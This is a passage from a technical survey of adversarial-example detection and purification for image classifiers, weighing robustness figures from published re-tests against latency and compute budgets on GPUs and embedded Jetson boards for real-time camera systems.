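Early stopping saves passes for detectors as well as for smoothing. In *Detecting Adversarial Samples for Deep Neural Networks through Mutation Testing*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2018) count how often random changes to the input alter the base model's answer, and apply the *sequential probability ratio test* to that count.

1. Choose two rates of change, p₀ slightly below the level that should raise an alarm and p₁ slightly above it.
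2. Run one altered copy, and update the number of copies n and the number of changed answers c.
3. Calculate how much better p₁ explains the results than p₀ does: R = p₁ᶜ(1 − p₁)ⁿ⁻ᶜ / (p₀ᶜ(1 − p₀)ⁿ⁻ᶜ).
4. Flag the input if R is at least (1 − β)/α, accept it if R is at most β/(1 − α), and otherwise return to step 2.

Here α is the acceptable rate of false positives and β the acceptable rate of missed attacks. If both are 1%, the limits are 99 and 1/99.

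Suppose p₀ is 10% and p₁ is 30%. Each changed answer multiplies R by 3, and each unchanged one multiplies it by 0.78. Five changes in a row are enough to flag an input, and 19 unchanged answers in a row are enough to accept it. On average, the test takes about 39 copies when 10% of answers change and 29 when 30% do. A fixed sample with the same error rates would need roughly 80. For the bell-curve model above, the average falls from 22 draws to about 9 when d = 1, and from 87 to about 36 when d = 0.5.

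A test can need many copies even when the ratio between the two rates is large. With the smallest random changes, Wang and colleagues found that answers changed on 0.13% of copies for normal MNIST images and 4.86% for images from a single-step attack, a 37-fold difference. But at a rate of 4.86%, a test needs more than 90 copies for a 99% chance of seeing even one change.

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Sample Detection for Deep Neural Network through Model Mutation Testing*, randomly change the network instead of the image, for example by reversing the activation of a few neurons. Their method detected 96.4% of attacked images on MNIST after running an average of 74.1 altered networks, and 90.6% on CIFAR-10 after 86.1. Altered networks are harder to process together than noisy copies of an image, because each network has its own weights.

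In one CIFAR-10 setting, the predicted label changed on 7% of altered networks for normal images, 28% to 56% for attacked images, and 40% for images that the original network had misclassified without any attack. The detector therefore can't distinguish an attack from an ordinary misclassification. An operator may want alerts for both, but a model that makes many mistakes will also trigger many alarms.

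The reason attacked images are so sensitive is less clear. Wang and colleagues suggest that most attacks stop just past the boundary between two classes, so a slight shift of the boundary changes the predicted class. But when Roth and colleagues measured the distance to the nearest boundary, images from their attack were farther away on average (0.37) than natural images (0.27). They describe the attacked image as sitting in a narrow cone surrounded by the true class, so that a step in almost any random direction leads back towards that class.

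As with smoothing, borderline inputs take longest. In the bell-curve model, an input halfway between the two groups needs about as many draws on average as the fixed test. If the deadline passes before the test reaches a decision, flagging the input causes more false alarms, while accepting it gives an attacker a reason to craft inputs that fall between the groups.

### False alarms in a stream

At 30 frames per second, even a 1% false-positive rate produces 18 false alarms a minute. The log-odds test's best rate of 0.2% would produce 3.6 a minute, and feature squeezing's 4.9% on CIFAR-10 would produce about 89.

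Most alarms will be false if attacks are rare. Suppose one input in 10,000 is an attack, and the detector flags 99% of attacks and 1% of harmless inputs. Among a million inputs, it flags 99 attacks and 9,999 harmless inputs, so about one alarm in a hundred is real. For this reason, Xu and colleagues chose their thresholds by false-positive rate rather than overall accuracy. A false alarm that makes a car brake is harder to tolerate than one that only triggers a second, more computationally intensive check.

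One false alarm per hour would be more acceptable for a car. In the simple model this takes only 44 draws for d = 1, but harmless images must react to noise in very similar ways. The rate is also hard to verify, because an operator would need about 324,000 independent harmless frames without a single alarm to be 95% confident of it. That is three hours of video at 30 frames per second, and far more in practice because neighbouring frames look alike.

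The system could also wait for three flagged frames in a row before raising an alarm, which would add only 67 milliseconds. If false positives were independent across frames, a 1% rate per frame would fall to one in a million, or about one false alarm every nine hours. Errors caused by fresh noise are independent, but a strange reflection or other unusual scene that causes an error in one frame will probably cause errors in the next two as well.

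*On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples* (Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues, 2017) describes a test that compares a batch of inputs with the training data. It needs between 10 and 100 inputs to detect an attack reliably. At about 30 frames per second, collecting 50 frames takes 1.7 seconds, and the test still can't identify which frames the attacker altered.

### Detectors that read a single pass

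Some recent detectors avoid repeated runs. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) describes one that uses a single forward pass through a ResNet, so it needs much less memory than a detector that processes several altered copies together. It takes 0.12 seconds per image, almost the length of four frames at 30 frames per second. In the paper's comparison, feature squeezing was faster despite its extra passes, though according to the paper such lightweight methods are less robust or use more memory. A single pass therefore doesn't guarantee low latency, because the analysis after the pass can take longer than the pass.

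*KoALA* (Li and Shoukry, 2025) classifies the internal features of an image with two different measures of similarity and flags the image if the two resulting classes differ. One measure reacts to small changes spread over many features, and the other to large changes in a few. The method requires fine-tuning an image encoder on clean images, but no examples of attacks. Li and Shoukry prove that it detects attacks under certain conditions, which an attacker would try to violate. Their experiments on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet support this result when the conditions hold.

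*FeatureLens* (2025) describes a small detector that uses image features and is intended for real-time use on embedded devices. The detector performed well against three standard attack methods and DAmageNet, a ready-made collection of adversarial images, but none of these target the detector itself.

Claims of high detection rates deserve caution even without a new attack. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2021) proved that a detector robust to changes up to a distance ε can be turned into a classifier robust up to ε/2. Given an altered image, the classifier searches every image within ε/2 of it for one the detector accepts, and returns the base model's answer for that image. The search succeeds because the original clean image lies within that distance. Any image it finds is at most ε from the original, so a robust detector would have rejected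 it if the base model's answer were wrong.

The search is far too slow to use in practice, but it provides a check on published results. Tramèr applied this check to 14 detectors, and for 12 of them the claimed detection rates implied a classifier far more robust than the best known at the time.

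## Cleaning the input before classifying it

Tramèr's slow classifier searches near an altered image for one that the detector accepts. For every live input, purifiers run a similar search that needs less computation, then pass the result to the base model, so the system can still return an answer during an attack. Early purifiers mostly used optimisation and many newer ones use diffusion models, but both have to run their steps in sequence.

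### Purification by optimisation

An optimising purifier needs a score for how suspicious an image looks, and it has to calculate this score without knowing the correct class. If L is the score, the purifier looks for the correction δ that solves

min L(x + δ), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε_p,

where ε_p limits the size of the correction. A typical search has four steps.

1. Run the image through the network and calculate L.
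2. Run backwards through the network to find how each pixel affects L.
3. Shift every pixel slightly in the direction that lowers L.
4. Repeat this a fixed number of times, then classify the result.

SOAP, a purifier from 2020, makes two altered views of the image and scores the image by how much the base model's outputs on them differ. It takes five steps at each of 11 values of ε_p and keeps the result with the lowest score. With two views per step, this takes 110 forward and 110 backward passes, plus one pass to classify the result. Croce and colleagues found that SOAP took 518 times as long as the base model alone.

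The number of passes is only a rough guide to running time. Another defence in the same study corrects the signals inside the network instead of the image. It needs five forward and four backward passes per prediction, but took 59 times as long as the base model.

### The 2022 re-test

Croce and colleagues tested nine defences, of which seven are purifiers and two adjust the network itself. The table gives robust accuracy, the share of attacked CIFAR-10 images that each system classified correctly. The attacker could change each pixel value by up to 8 steps out of 255, or up to 2 for the defence that corrects internal signals.

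| Defence | Overhead factor | Reported | Re-tested | Base model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final layers that settle to a stable state | 2 | 57.8% | 52.2% | 53.9% |
| One step guided by an extra network | 4 | 65.1% | 12.6% | 7.7% |
| Two steps towards higher confidence | 8 | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% |
| Ten steps guided by an attack detector | 40 | 52.7% | 43.8% | 49.3% |
| Twenty steps that raise the loss for all classes | 46 | 65.7% | 61.0% | 63.0% |
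| Correction of internal signals | 59 | 34.5% | 5.6% | 0.0% |
| ADP, a denoising network run 200 times | 176 | 69.7% | 33.7% | 0.0% |
| Forty steps that compare altered views | 407 | 63.8% | 58.4% | 59.4% |
| SOAP | 518 | 51.0% | 3.7% | 0.0% |

Every reported figure fell in the re-test, and four defences did worse than the base model alone. Three of those four gaps are only one or two percentage points and could be due to chance in tests on about 1,000 images. ADP improved most on its base model, from zero to 33.7%, but the adversarially trained base models in the table reach 49% to 67% with a single pass.

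The third defence in the table could not have worked, because it changes the image to make the base model more confident in the class it has already chosen, which leaves the class the same. It does change the slope that many attacks follow. When Croce and colleagues used an attack that needs only the final label, robust accuracy was 66.6% with or without the defence.

Some of the original figures were too high because AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, by default returns the unaltered image whenever an attack fails. Several research teams attacked the base model and then tested their purifier on the resulting images, many of which were therefore clean. This method gave the 40-step purifier a robust accuracy of 67.0%. The figure was 63.9% when all the images were altered, and 58.4% when the attack also took the purifier into account.

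To attack the purifiers directly, Croce and colleagues often used a shortcut called BPDA. The attack runs the real purifier, but calculates which way to change the image as if the purifier had left it unchanged. Against SOAP, they also averaged the directions from all the intermediate images, which reduced robust accuracy to 3.7%.

### Purification with diffusion models

The study is now mainly of historical interest, because all nine defences date from 2020 to 2022 and newer purifiers often use diffusion models. These networks are trained to remove noise from images and are mostly used to generate pictures from pure noise. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) introduced DiffPure, which works in three stages.

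1. Add Gaussian noise ε to the input: x(t*) = √α·x + √(1 − α)·ε. The setting t* lies between 0 and 1, and a higher t* means a smaller α and more noise.
2. Remove the noise in small steps from t* back to 0, running the diffusion model once per step.
3. Classify the result with the base model.

The noise masks the attacker's small changes, and the diffusion model then reconstructs an ordinary-looking image. Nie and colleagues proved that the statistical difference between clean and attacked images never grows as the defence adds noise. But *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) explains that too little noise leaves the attack in place, while too much destroys image content the classifier needs.

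This trade-off limits how far an operator can speed up DiffPure by adding less noise. The step size is 0.001, so t* = 0.1 on CIFAR-10 means 100 steps and t* = 0.15 on ImageNet means 150. For photographs of faces, Nie and colleagues used t* of 0.4 to 0.5, or 400 to 500 steps. The best t* on CIFAR-10 ranged from 0.075 to 0.15 depending on the attack type, so a defence tuned for speed against one attack may add too little noise for another.

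Nie and colleagues describe DiffPure as too slow for real-time tasks. It takes 100 steps to purify a CIFAR-10 image, so each step could take at most a third of a millisecond to fit within one 33-millisecond frame. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) ran a diffusion model and a classifier on 825 CIFAR-10 images per second, or 1.2 milliseconds each, in batches of 1,000 on an A100 GPU. At that rate, 100 steps would take 0.12 seconds, or almost four frames. An image processed alone would take longer because it can't make full use of the GPU.

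In its original tests, DiffPure seemed accurate enough to justify some of this computation. With a WideResNet classifier, it reached a robust accuracy of 70.6% on CIFAR-10, compared with 65.2% for the best adversarially trained model of the same size without extra training data. Its advantage was larger against attacks not used in adversarial training. A model adversarially trained against small pixel changes scored 49.0% against that kind of attack, but 4.8% against one that slightly warps the image. DiffPure scored 70.0% and 55.0% against the same two attacks.

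These results depend on how well the attack computes gradients back through 100 random steps. Storing every step takes a lot of memory, so Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method, which reconstructs the steps by solving a second equation. The defence's robust accuracy was 70.6% against this attack and 81.4% against a cruder one based on BPDA.

Later tests lowered the figure again. *Rectifying Adversarial Sample with Low Entropy Prior for Test-Time Defense* (Ma, Fu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 2023 re-evaluation showed diffusion purification losing much of its robustness when the attack calculates its direction differently. A drop of 5.4 percentage points would erase DiffPure's lead over adversarial training on CIFAR-10. DiffPure may still have an advantage against unfamiliar attacks, but those figures came from the same kind of test.

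### One denoising step for each noisy copy

Diffusion models can also help with randomised smoothing, where the base model has to recognise noisy copies of each input. *Denoised Smoothing* (2020) introduced the idea of placing a denoiser in front of an existing classifier, so the classifier needs no retraining. Carlini and colleagues replaced the specially trained denoiser with a published diffusion model and ran it only once per copy.

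1. Find the diffusion setting that matches the smoothing noise by solving σ² = (1 − α)/α.
2. Add the noise to the input and multiply the result by √α.
3. Run the diffusion model once and take its estimate of the clean image.
4. Classify the estimate and count the answer as one vote.

For example, σ = 0.25 on the usual pixel scale from 0 to 1 becomes 0.5 on the model's scale from −1 to 1, so α is 0.8.

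A single run is enough because a diffusion model estimates the fully clean image each time it runs. The usual procedure mixes this estimate with the noisy image and repeats the step many times. This produces better pictures when starting from pure noise, but Carlini and colleagues found that classifiers were more accurate on images denoised in one step. They suggest that the first estimate already contains all the available information about the image, and that later steps can only lose some of it by adding fresh noise. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) also notes that errors accumulate over many steps.

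Here the faster method also gives better protection. On ImageNet, it certified a radius of 0.5 for 71.1% of images, compared with 49% for the original smoothed classifier. Part of the gain comes from much larger networks and extra training data. At a radius of 3, it certified 13.1% of images, about the same as the original's 12% and well below the best specialised methods.

One-step denoising removes the steps but not the copies. The table compares the number of denoiser passes per CIFAR-10 image.

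| Use | Steps per copy | Copies | Denoiser passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| Vote with one-step denoising | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| Certificate with one-step denoising | 1 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Certificate with 100 steps per copy | 100 | 100,000 | 10,000,000 |

The third row still takes about two minutes on an A100 at 825 copies per second. A 100-copy vote needs as many denoiser passes as DiffPure, but it can run them in parallel, while DiffPure has to run its steps in sequence. Unlike DiffPure, the vote also has a known error rate relative to the smoothed classifier.

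Even one step is slow on full-size photographs. Carlini and colleagues report a latency of 1.5 seconds per image on an A100 at a batch size of 32, but that figure is probably for the whole batch, or 47 milliseconds per copy. At that rate, one certificate with 10,000 copies would take just under eight minutes. If each copy took 1.5 seconds, a certificate would take more than four hours, and their test on 1,000 images would take about 174 days of computing time for each noise level. DiffPure appears to use the same diffusion model on ImageNet, so its 150 steps would take about 7 seconds of computing time per image at 47 milliseconds each.

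### Distilled and small purifiers

A live system that doesn't need a certificate could run a one-step purifier on a single copy of the input. *Instant Adversarial Purification with Adversarial Consistency Distillation* (2024) identifies the many denoising steps as the main obstacle to practical use and aims to avoid them through *consistency distillation*, which trains a fast network to imitate a slow diffusion model. The network learns to output the same clean image from every point along a path from noisy to clean, so a single run can replace the whole path.

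An experiment by Nie and colleagues suggests that this could weaken the protection. DiffPure adds a little fresh noise at every step. When they replaced this with an equivalent process that adds noise only at the start, accuracy on clean images rose slightly, from 89.0% to 90.8%, but robust accuracy fell from 70.6% to 39.9%. Consistency distillation normally imitates the second process, so a distilled purifier may be similarly vulnerable unless it is also trained to resist attacks.

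Another possible explanation for the gap is that the 70.6% partly reflects a weak attack, since fresh noise at every step makes the attacker's gradients less accurate. If so, a distilled purifier would lose less real protection than the comparison suggests. It would also be easier both to test properly and to attack, because testers and attackers can compute exact gradients through its single network pass with little memory.

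When purification is reduced to a single step, the purifier's size determines most of the computation. The ImageNet denoiser used by Carlini and colleagues has 552 million parameters, compared with 305 million for the classifier. Together they take at least 47 milliseconds per image on a data-centre card, which is longer than the 33 milliseconds available per frame at 30 frames per second.

A purifier for a phone or a car camera would have to be much smaller. In the earlier timings by Lin and colleagues, the Jetson board took about nine times as long per copy as an A100. At that ratio, the same two networks would take about 430 milliseconds per image on the Jetson, so fitting them into half the time available for each frame would require cutting the computation by a factor of about 26. A small network doesn't guarantee a useful defence. The detector-guided purifier in the 2022 re-test used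 a deliberately light extra network, but it lowered robust accuracy from 49.3% to 43.8% and took 40 times as long as the base model.

### Repeated correction

In 2025, Ma and colleagues instead added more steps. Their method, REAL, relies on the observation that a base model often misclassifies attacked images with high confidence. REAL first changes the image to make the model less certain, which should weaken the attack, and then changes it again to make the model more certain. It repeats both stages for up to five rounds, or stops earlier if the image looks clean.

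Adding REAL to SOAP raised the purification time from 0.69 to 3.03 seconds per CIFAR-10 picture, with pictures processed one at a time. Ma and colleagues attribute this increase, which they describe as roughly fivefold, to the five rounds. A video at 30 frames per second would advance about 91 frames in 3.03 seconds. Accuracy improved with each round up to the fifth and then levelled off.

The gain in protection depends heavily on the attack. With a ResNet-18 as the base model, the lowest accuracy across seven ordinary attacks rose from 51.0% to 58.3%, while accuracy on clean images fell from 84.1% to 78.8%. Ma and colleagues then used the attack that Croce and colleagues had designed for SOAP, and the table shows the resulting accuracy.

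| Base model | No purifier | SOAP | SOAP with REAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 4.0% | 3.6% | 18.7% |
| WideResNet | 17.2% | 11.3% | 20.5% |

On the WideResNet, SOAP alone did worse than no purifier, and the full method gained only 3.3 percentage points over the undefended model. Ma and colleagues interpret this as significant protection even against an attacker who knows the defence. That seems generous, because the method takes three seconds and still misclassifies about four out of five attacked images.

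They also combined REAL with ADP, the denoising purifier from the 2022 study, and reported at least 92.1% accuracy across the seven ordinary attacks. In the same comparison, DiffPure scored at least 88.7% on a WideResNet, 18 percentage points more than Nie and colleagues measured with an attack that took the purifier into account. The 92.1% is therefore not evidence of robustness against an adaptive attacker.

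Older purifiers that take longer to run have not reliably given more protection either. PixelDefend, from 2018, took 40.5 seconds per CIFAR-10 image in Ma and colleagues' timings, but Nie and colleagues list its robust accuracy as 9% under an attack designed for purifiers.

### Moving the work out of live use

*A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua, 2025) treats purification as inferring which clean image the attacker probably started from, given the altered one. Most purifiers choose a single clean image. A fuller method would consider many possible originals and weight the prediction for each by how likely the attacker was to turn it into the altered image.

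The simplest version uses the training images as the possible originals and repeats the calculation for several versions of the model. With 50,000 training images and ten versions, each live input would need 500,000 such weights. Arce and colleagues note that the method also has to keep the whole training set in memory, and that for many attacks nobody can calculate the weights directly. They therefore train the model on simulated attacks beforehand, so live predictions need no search for the original image.

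*Robust Feature Inference* (Singh, Sabanayagam and colleagues, 2023) introduces a method of the same name that works on trained networks and also adds no computation at run time. A classifier's last layer multiplies a list of internal features by a set of weights for each class. The method removes the parts of those weights that rely on fragile features.

1. Run the training images through the network and calculate how their internal features vary together.
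2. Split this variation into independent directions. Direction u has variance λ.
3. Score each direction for each class c as λ(β_cᵀu)², where β_c is the list of weights for that class.
4. Keep the directions with the highest scores and remove the rest from the weights.

A direction scores highly if the features vary a lot along it and the class depends on it. An attacker can shift the features only by a small amount, which matters less where the natural variation is large. The new weights replace the old ones, so the network stays the same size and its overhead factor remains 1. Singh and colleagues report consistent gains in robustness on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet and ImageNet, including on models that were already adversarially trained.

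## Running copies in parallel and sharing layers between them

A defence that votes over noisy copies can save time by running the copies in parallel, which reduces latency but not the amount of computation. It can also share layers between copies by running part of the network once and reusing the result. This reduces both latency and computation, but makes it harder to prove a certified radius.

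### What a batch does on a graphics processor

A graphics processor (GPU) has thousands of arithmetic units, and one small image rarely keeps them all busy. For each layer, the chip also has to start the calculation and read the weights from memory, which takes about as long for eight images as for one. In a batch, the copies share this fixed work. A rough formula for the time to process b copies together is

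t(b) ≈ max( t₀, b/r ),

where t₀ is the time for one copy and r is the highest number of images per second that the chip can process. The first r·t₀ copies take about as long as one. After that the chip is full, and latency grows in proportion to b.

In *DEEP-GAP*, Palaniappan (2026) timed image classifiers on two NVIDIA server cards, the older T4 and the newer L4, in batches of 1 to 512 images. On the T4, ResNet-50 took about 10 milliseconds for one image and about 1,400 for a batch of 512. Its highest rate was 382 images per second, so by the formula the T4 is full after about four copies. In 33 milliseconds it could process three copies one at a time, or about nine in a batch if latency rises linearly between the two timings.

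The pattern is similar on an embedded chip. According to NVIDIA's *Jetson Benchmarks*, a ResNet classifier on the Jetson AGX Orin, a board for robots and vehicles, takes 0.64 milliseconds for one image and 2.18 milliseconds for eight sent together. The highest rate is 6,424 images per second, so the formula again gives about four copies that can run in almost the same time as one. For eight, the formula predicts 1.25 milliseconds, well below the measured time, probably because the chip is used more fully as batches grow and reaches its highest rate only with larger ones.

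Large models can allow bigger batches before a small chip is fully used. *Accelerating VLA Inference with Perturbation Informed Execution* (2026) reports timings for π0.5, a model that turns camera images and instructions into robot movements. On a Jetson Orin, π0.5 took 310 milliseconds at a batch size of 1 and 677 at a batch size of 20, only 2.2 times as long. But a single pass took 127 milliseconds even on the newer Jetson Thor, so batching can't bring this model within a 33-millisecond limit.

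*How Fast Can I Run My VLA?* (2026) helps explain the difference. In a related robot model, the part that chooses movements spends most of its time loading weights from memory, and extra copies can use the same weights. The part that handles images already processes 768 pieces of the image at once, which is enough to keep the arithmetic units of most GPUs busy. A vision model of this kind would therefore gain less from batching on a server card. On the Jetson Thor, memory speed limits both parts.

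Ordinary processors have much less idle capacity. In *GDEV-AI* (2026), ResNet-50 on an old Xeon server processor took 210 milliseconds for one image and about 2,300 for 16 together, only about a third less than running them one at a time.

### How many copies fit between two frames

The table shows how many copies each chip could finish in 33 milliseconds if it did nothing else, counting only complete batches. The L4 times follow from the highest rates Palaniappan measured. The Orin Nano figures come from Chakraborty, Tavernier and colleagues (2025), who ran YOLOv8n, a small object detector, in *Profiling Concurrent Vision Inference Workloads on NVIDIA Jetson*. TensorRT is NVIDIA's software for adapting a network to a particular chip.

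| Chip | Network | Batch size | Time per batch | Copies in 33 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L4 | ResNet-50, 32-bit | 8 | 7.5 ms | 32 |
| L4 | ResNet-50, 16-bit | 8 | 4.1 ms | 56 |
| L4 | ResNet-50, 8-bit, TensorRT | 32 | 2.4 ms | 416 |
| Jetson AGX Orin | ResNet, TensorRT | 1 | 0.64 ms | 51 |
| Jetson AGX Orin | ResNet, TensorRT | 8 | 2.18 ms | 120 |
| Jetson Orin Nano | YOLOv8n, 8-bit, TensorRT | 1 | 4.8 ms | 6 |
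| Jetson Orin Nano | YOLOv8n, 8-bit, TensorRT | 16 | 50 ms | 0 |

The last row shows that a larger batch can raise throughput and still miss the deadline. The Orin Nano processed 320 images per second in batches of 16, compared with 210 when it processed them one at a time, but each batch took longer than the interval between frames. Very large batches can reduce throughput. On the L4, a batch of 512 at 8-bit precision took about 65 milliseconds, whereas 16 batches of 32 would take about 38.

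The L4 figures are probably optimistic. Palaniappan excluded the time to send images to the card, and the highest rates may come from unusually good runs. For the smaller ResNet-18, the highest rate works out to 2.3 milliseconds for eight images, although the reported median for a single image is about 4 milliseconds.

Software can affect speed more than the chip does. *DeFM* (2026) reports 17.79 milliseconds for one image with a ResNet-50 on the Jetson AGX Orin, 28 times NVIDIA's figure for the same board. Most of the gap is probably due to DeFM's use of PyTorch, a general-purpose framework, without further optimisation, although the two networks are not identical. Speed also did not follow the number of arithmetic operations. EfficientNet-B4 needs about as many as ResNet-18 but took 39.67 milliseconds on the Orin, compared with 8.67 for ResNet-18.

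The copies should also run as a single batch. Chakraborty and colleagues tested several processes at once on the Orin Nano, each with its own copy of the network. Two processes ran without much interference, but each execution took about 30 times as long with four processes and about 70 times as long with eight. The processes took turns, and the processor spent much of its time switching between them.

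### When the chip is already busy

Batching the noisy copies makes a vote faster only if the chip would otherwise be partly idle. A server that already fills its batches with requests from many users has no spare capacity, so every noisy copy takes the place of another user's image.

On the Orin Nano, YOLOv8n drew about 4.5 watts when processing one image at a time and 5.9 watts in batches of 16, but batching used about 14% less energy per image because throughput was higher. The board lowers its clock speed as it approaches its power limit, so a computationally heavy vote may also slow down other work.

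Some boards, such as the Jetson AGX Orin, have a separate accelerator for neural networks alongside the GPU. *Edge Physical AI Deployment of Vision Transformers on Heterogeneous Edge GPU* (2026) reports that a vision model running entirely on the Orin's accelerator processes 53 images per second, or about 19 milliseconds per image. At that speed, the accelerator could run one copy per frame while the GPU did other work, if the two did not slow each other down.

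### Sharing the early layers

Layer sharing reduces the total computation. The early layers, often called the *trunk*, process the clean input once. The defence then adds different noise to the trunk's output for each copy and runs only the remaining layers, the *head*, on the noisy versions. If the trunk accounts for a fraction s of a forward pass, N copies cost

s + N(1 − s)

passes. With s = 0.8 and N = 10, that is 0.8 + 2 = 2.8 passes instead of 10.

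The speed-up cannot exceed 1/(1 − s), because the heads still run N times. For s = 0.8, the limit is a factor of five. A hundred copies would need as much computation as 20.8 full passes, and the 110-second ImageNet certificate would still take 22 seconds. Moving the noise closer to the output increases s, but leaves fewer layers in which random changes can counteract an attack.

The dropout detector described earlier has no guaranteed radius, so its copies can share layers without weakening any guarantee. A smoothed classifier loses its usual guarantee if its copies share layers, because that guarantee assumes the noise is added to the input.

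### Certificates with noise inside the network

Smoothing the head proves only that the answer stays the same when the trunk's output moves by less than some distance. To turn this into a radius around the image, the defence needs to know how far a small change to the image can move that output. If the trunk has a Lipschitz constant L and the noise added to its output has standard deviation σ_f, the certified radius around the image is

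R = (σ_f / L) · Φ⁻¹(p_A).

With σ_f = 0.25 and p_A = 0.9, the certified radius is 0.32 if L = 1 and 0.0064 if L = 50. Without a bound on L, there is no certified radius, however many copies agree. Scaling down the trunk's output tenfold doesn't help, because it reduces L tenfold but also makes the same noise ten times larger relative to the output.

PixelDP (Lecuyer et al., 2019) was an early certified defence that could add its noise inside the network. It limits the sensitivity of the layers before the noise, then uses results from differential privacy, a mathematical theory of how much one change to the input can affect a random output. The formula above instead applies the later smoothing bound to the head, but it also needs a limit on the trunk's sensitivity.

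This requirement makes a large trunk less attractive. Calculating a sensitivity limit is relatively easy for one or two layers, but those layers may account for only a small part of the computation. If 80% of the network has bounded sensitivity, the designer has accepted most of the restrictions of a Lipschitz network. It may then be better to bound the remaining layers too and certify each input with a single pass.

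A defence without a certificate can still share an ordinary trunk, but all copies then start from the same trunk output, so an attack that distorts it badly enough will mislead most of the heads together. There is also no noise before that point, so an attacker can calculate exactly how each pixel affects the trunk's output, and sharing reduces the attacker's computation as well as the defender's.

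### Ensembles with a common trunk

An ensemble of k separate networks takes k times as much compute per noisy copy as a single network. If the networks instead share a trunk that makes up a fraction s of a full pass, and each has its own head, each copy takes s + k(1 − s) passes, so ten heads with s = 0.8 again take 2.8 passes. If the noise is added to the input, the trunk has to run again for each copy, but the ordinary certificate remains valid because the trunk and heads together form the base model.

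The disadvantage is that the heads are less independent. Horváth and colleagues calculated how much averaging k networks reduces the random variation in their output:

variance of the ensemble / variance of one network = (1 + ζ(k − 1)) / k,

where ζ is the correlation between the networks. With ten networks, the ratio is 0.37 if ζ is 0.3 and 0.91 if ζ is 0.9. A common trunk would probably raise ζ, because noise that distorts the trunk's output affects every head. The heads might then take almost three times the computation of one network and remove little of the variation.

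Using smaller networks may be a better way to save computation. Horváth and colleagues found that three ResNet-20 networks trained on noisy images outperformed one ResNet-110, though together they had only 47% as many parameters. With consistency training, it took five ResNet-20s to outperform the ResNet-110, with 79% as many parameters in total. Ensembles of three to five networks gave most of the improvement available from larger ensembles.

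Differences between the networks can also help against attacks. In *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-trained Encoders*, Lei, Yang and Zhang (2026) combined three separate encoders, which turn images into features, each with its own classification head. They trained two encoders to resist attacks and the third only on clean images, and gave more weight to whichever was most confident. The attacker knew the public encoder's training method and data.

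In one test on animal pictures, the system classified 91.7% of clean images and 74.7% of attacked images correctly. Without the third encoder, accuracy was 84.5% on clean images and 72.5% on attacked ones. With all three encoders but no training against attacks, accuracy on attacked images was 59.4%. The third encoder therefore helped mainly with clean images, and robustness improved more from the training against attacks, which adds nothing to the running time. Sharing early layers between the encoders would save computation but remove much of the variety that Lei and colleagues rely on. Their results don't show how well the system would resist an attack designed against all three encoders at once.

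### Stopping when the first networks agree

An ensemble often doesn't need all its networks. K-consensus, a method by Horváth and colleagues, works as follows for each noisy copy.

1. Before deployment, rank the networks by their accuracy on noisy images.
2. Run the first K networks on the copy.
3. If they all choose the same class, average their outputs and stop.
4. Otherwise, run the remaining networks and average all the outputs.

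The certificate stays valid because the stopping rule is fixed beforehand and becomes part of the base model. The table shows the average certified radius on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.25 and the speed relative to running every network.

| Ensemble | K | Average certified radius | Relative speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 ResNet-110 | 1 | 0.546 | 10.0 |
| 10 ResNet-110 | 2 | 0.576 | 3.25 |
| 10 ResNet-110 | 5 | 0.583 | 1.59 |
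| 10 ResNet-110 | 10 | 0.583 | 1.00 |
| 50 ResNet-20 | 1 | 0.528 | 50.0 |
| 50 ResNet-20 | 2 | 0.544 | 6.50 |
| 50 ResNet-20 | 10 | 0.551 | 2.01 |
| 50 ResNet-20 | 50 | 0.551 | 1.00 |

With ten networks and K = 2, the first two agreed about 86% of the time, so each copy needed about three networks on average. This increased the radius by 5.5% over a single network, for roughly three times the computation. Running all ten increased it by 6.8%. The worst case is still ten networks per copy, which an attacker could try to cause with images on which the first two disagree.

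K-consensus seems more useful for offline certification than for a live vote. A camera system with time for 30 passes per frame can run one network on 30 copies or an average of three networks on ten. Ten copies are too few for PREDICT to return an answer at α = 0.001, even if they all agree.

*Toward a Generalized Defense Across Sparse, Continuous, and Structured Parameter Attacks* (Duan, Bai and Yang, 2026) describes a defence that also adds computation only for uncertain predictions, but it protects against tampering with the model's stored weights.

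### Compressing the base model

A smaller or less precise base model makes every copy faster. On the L4, ResNet-50 processed 1,068 images per second at 32-bit precision, 1,928 at 16-bit and 13,388 at 8-bit. Throughput rose sevenfold from 16-bit to 8-bit, although the card's theoretical arithmetic speed only doubles. Palaniappan used PyTorch for the first two tests and TensorRT for the third, so most of that increase probably comes from the change of software.

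The gain from quantisation alone can be much smaller, or absent. In *Jetson Thor AGX*, a post on NVIDIA's developer forum, a user reports that 8-bit precision made a model 37% faster than 16-bit on the Orin AGX but no faster on the Thor. The user tested only one image at a time, and larger batches might give a different result. Chakraborty and colleagues found that 8-bit models were slower than 16-bit ones on the old Jetson Nano because the chip doesn't fully support 8-bit arithmetic. YOLOv8n processed 20 images per second at 16-bit and about half as many at 8-bit.

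Kumari, Bhardwaj and Jindal (2023), in *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability*, warn that the theoretical guarantees may not hold after pruning or quantisation. This is true of certificates computed for the original network, but certificates computed by sampling the compressed network's votes are as valid as any others, although their radii may be smaller.

Quantisation may reduce the radius only slightly, because the 8-bit network in the tests by Ugare and colleagues rarely disagreed with the original. Inputs with the largest radii could lose more. The upper bound on disagreement in those tests averaged 0.9% of copies. If that many copies switched from class A to another class, the radius of an input with p_A = 99.9% would fall from 3.1σ to 2.3σ.

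### A budget for one camera system

Consider a 30-frame-per-second camera whose images go to a ResNet classifier on a Jetson AGX Orin. The following budget rests on six assumptions.

- Reading the sensor, tracking objects and deciding whether to brake take 15 of the 33 milliseconds, as in the earlier example.
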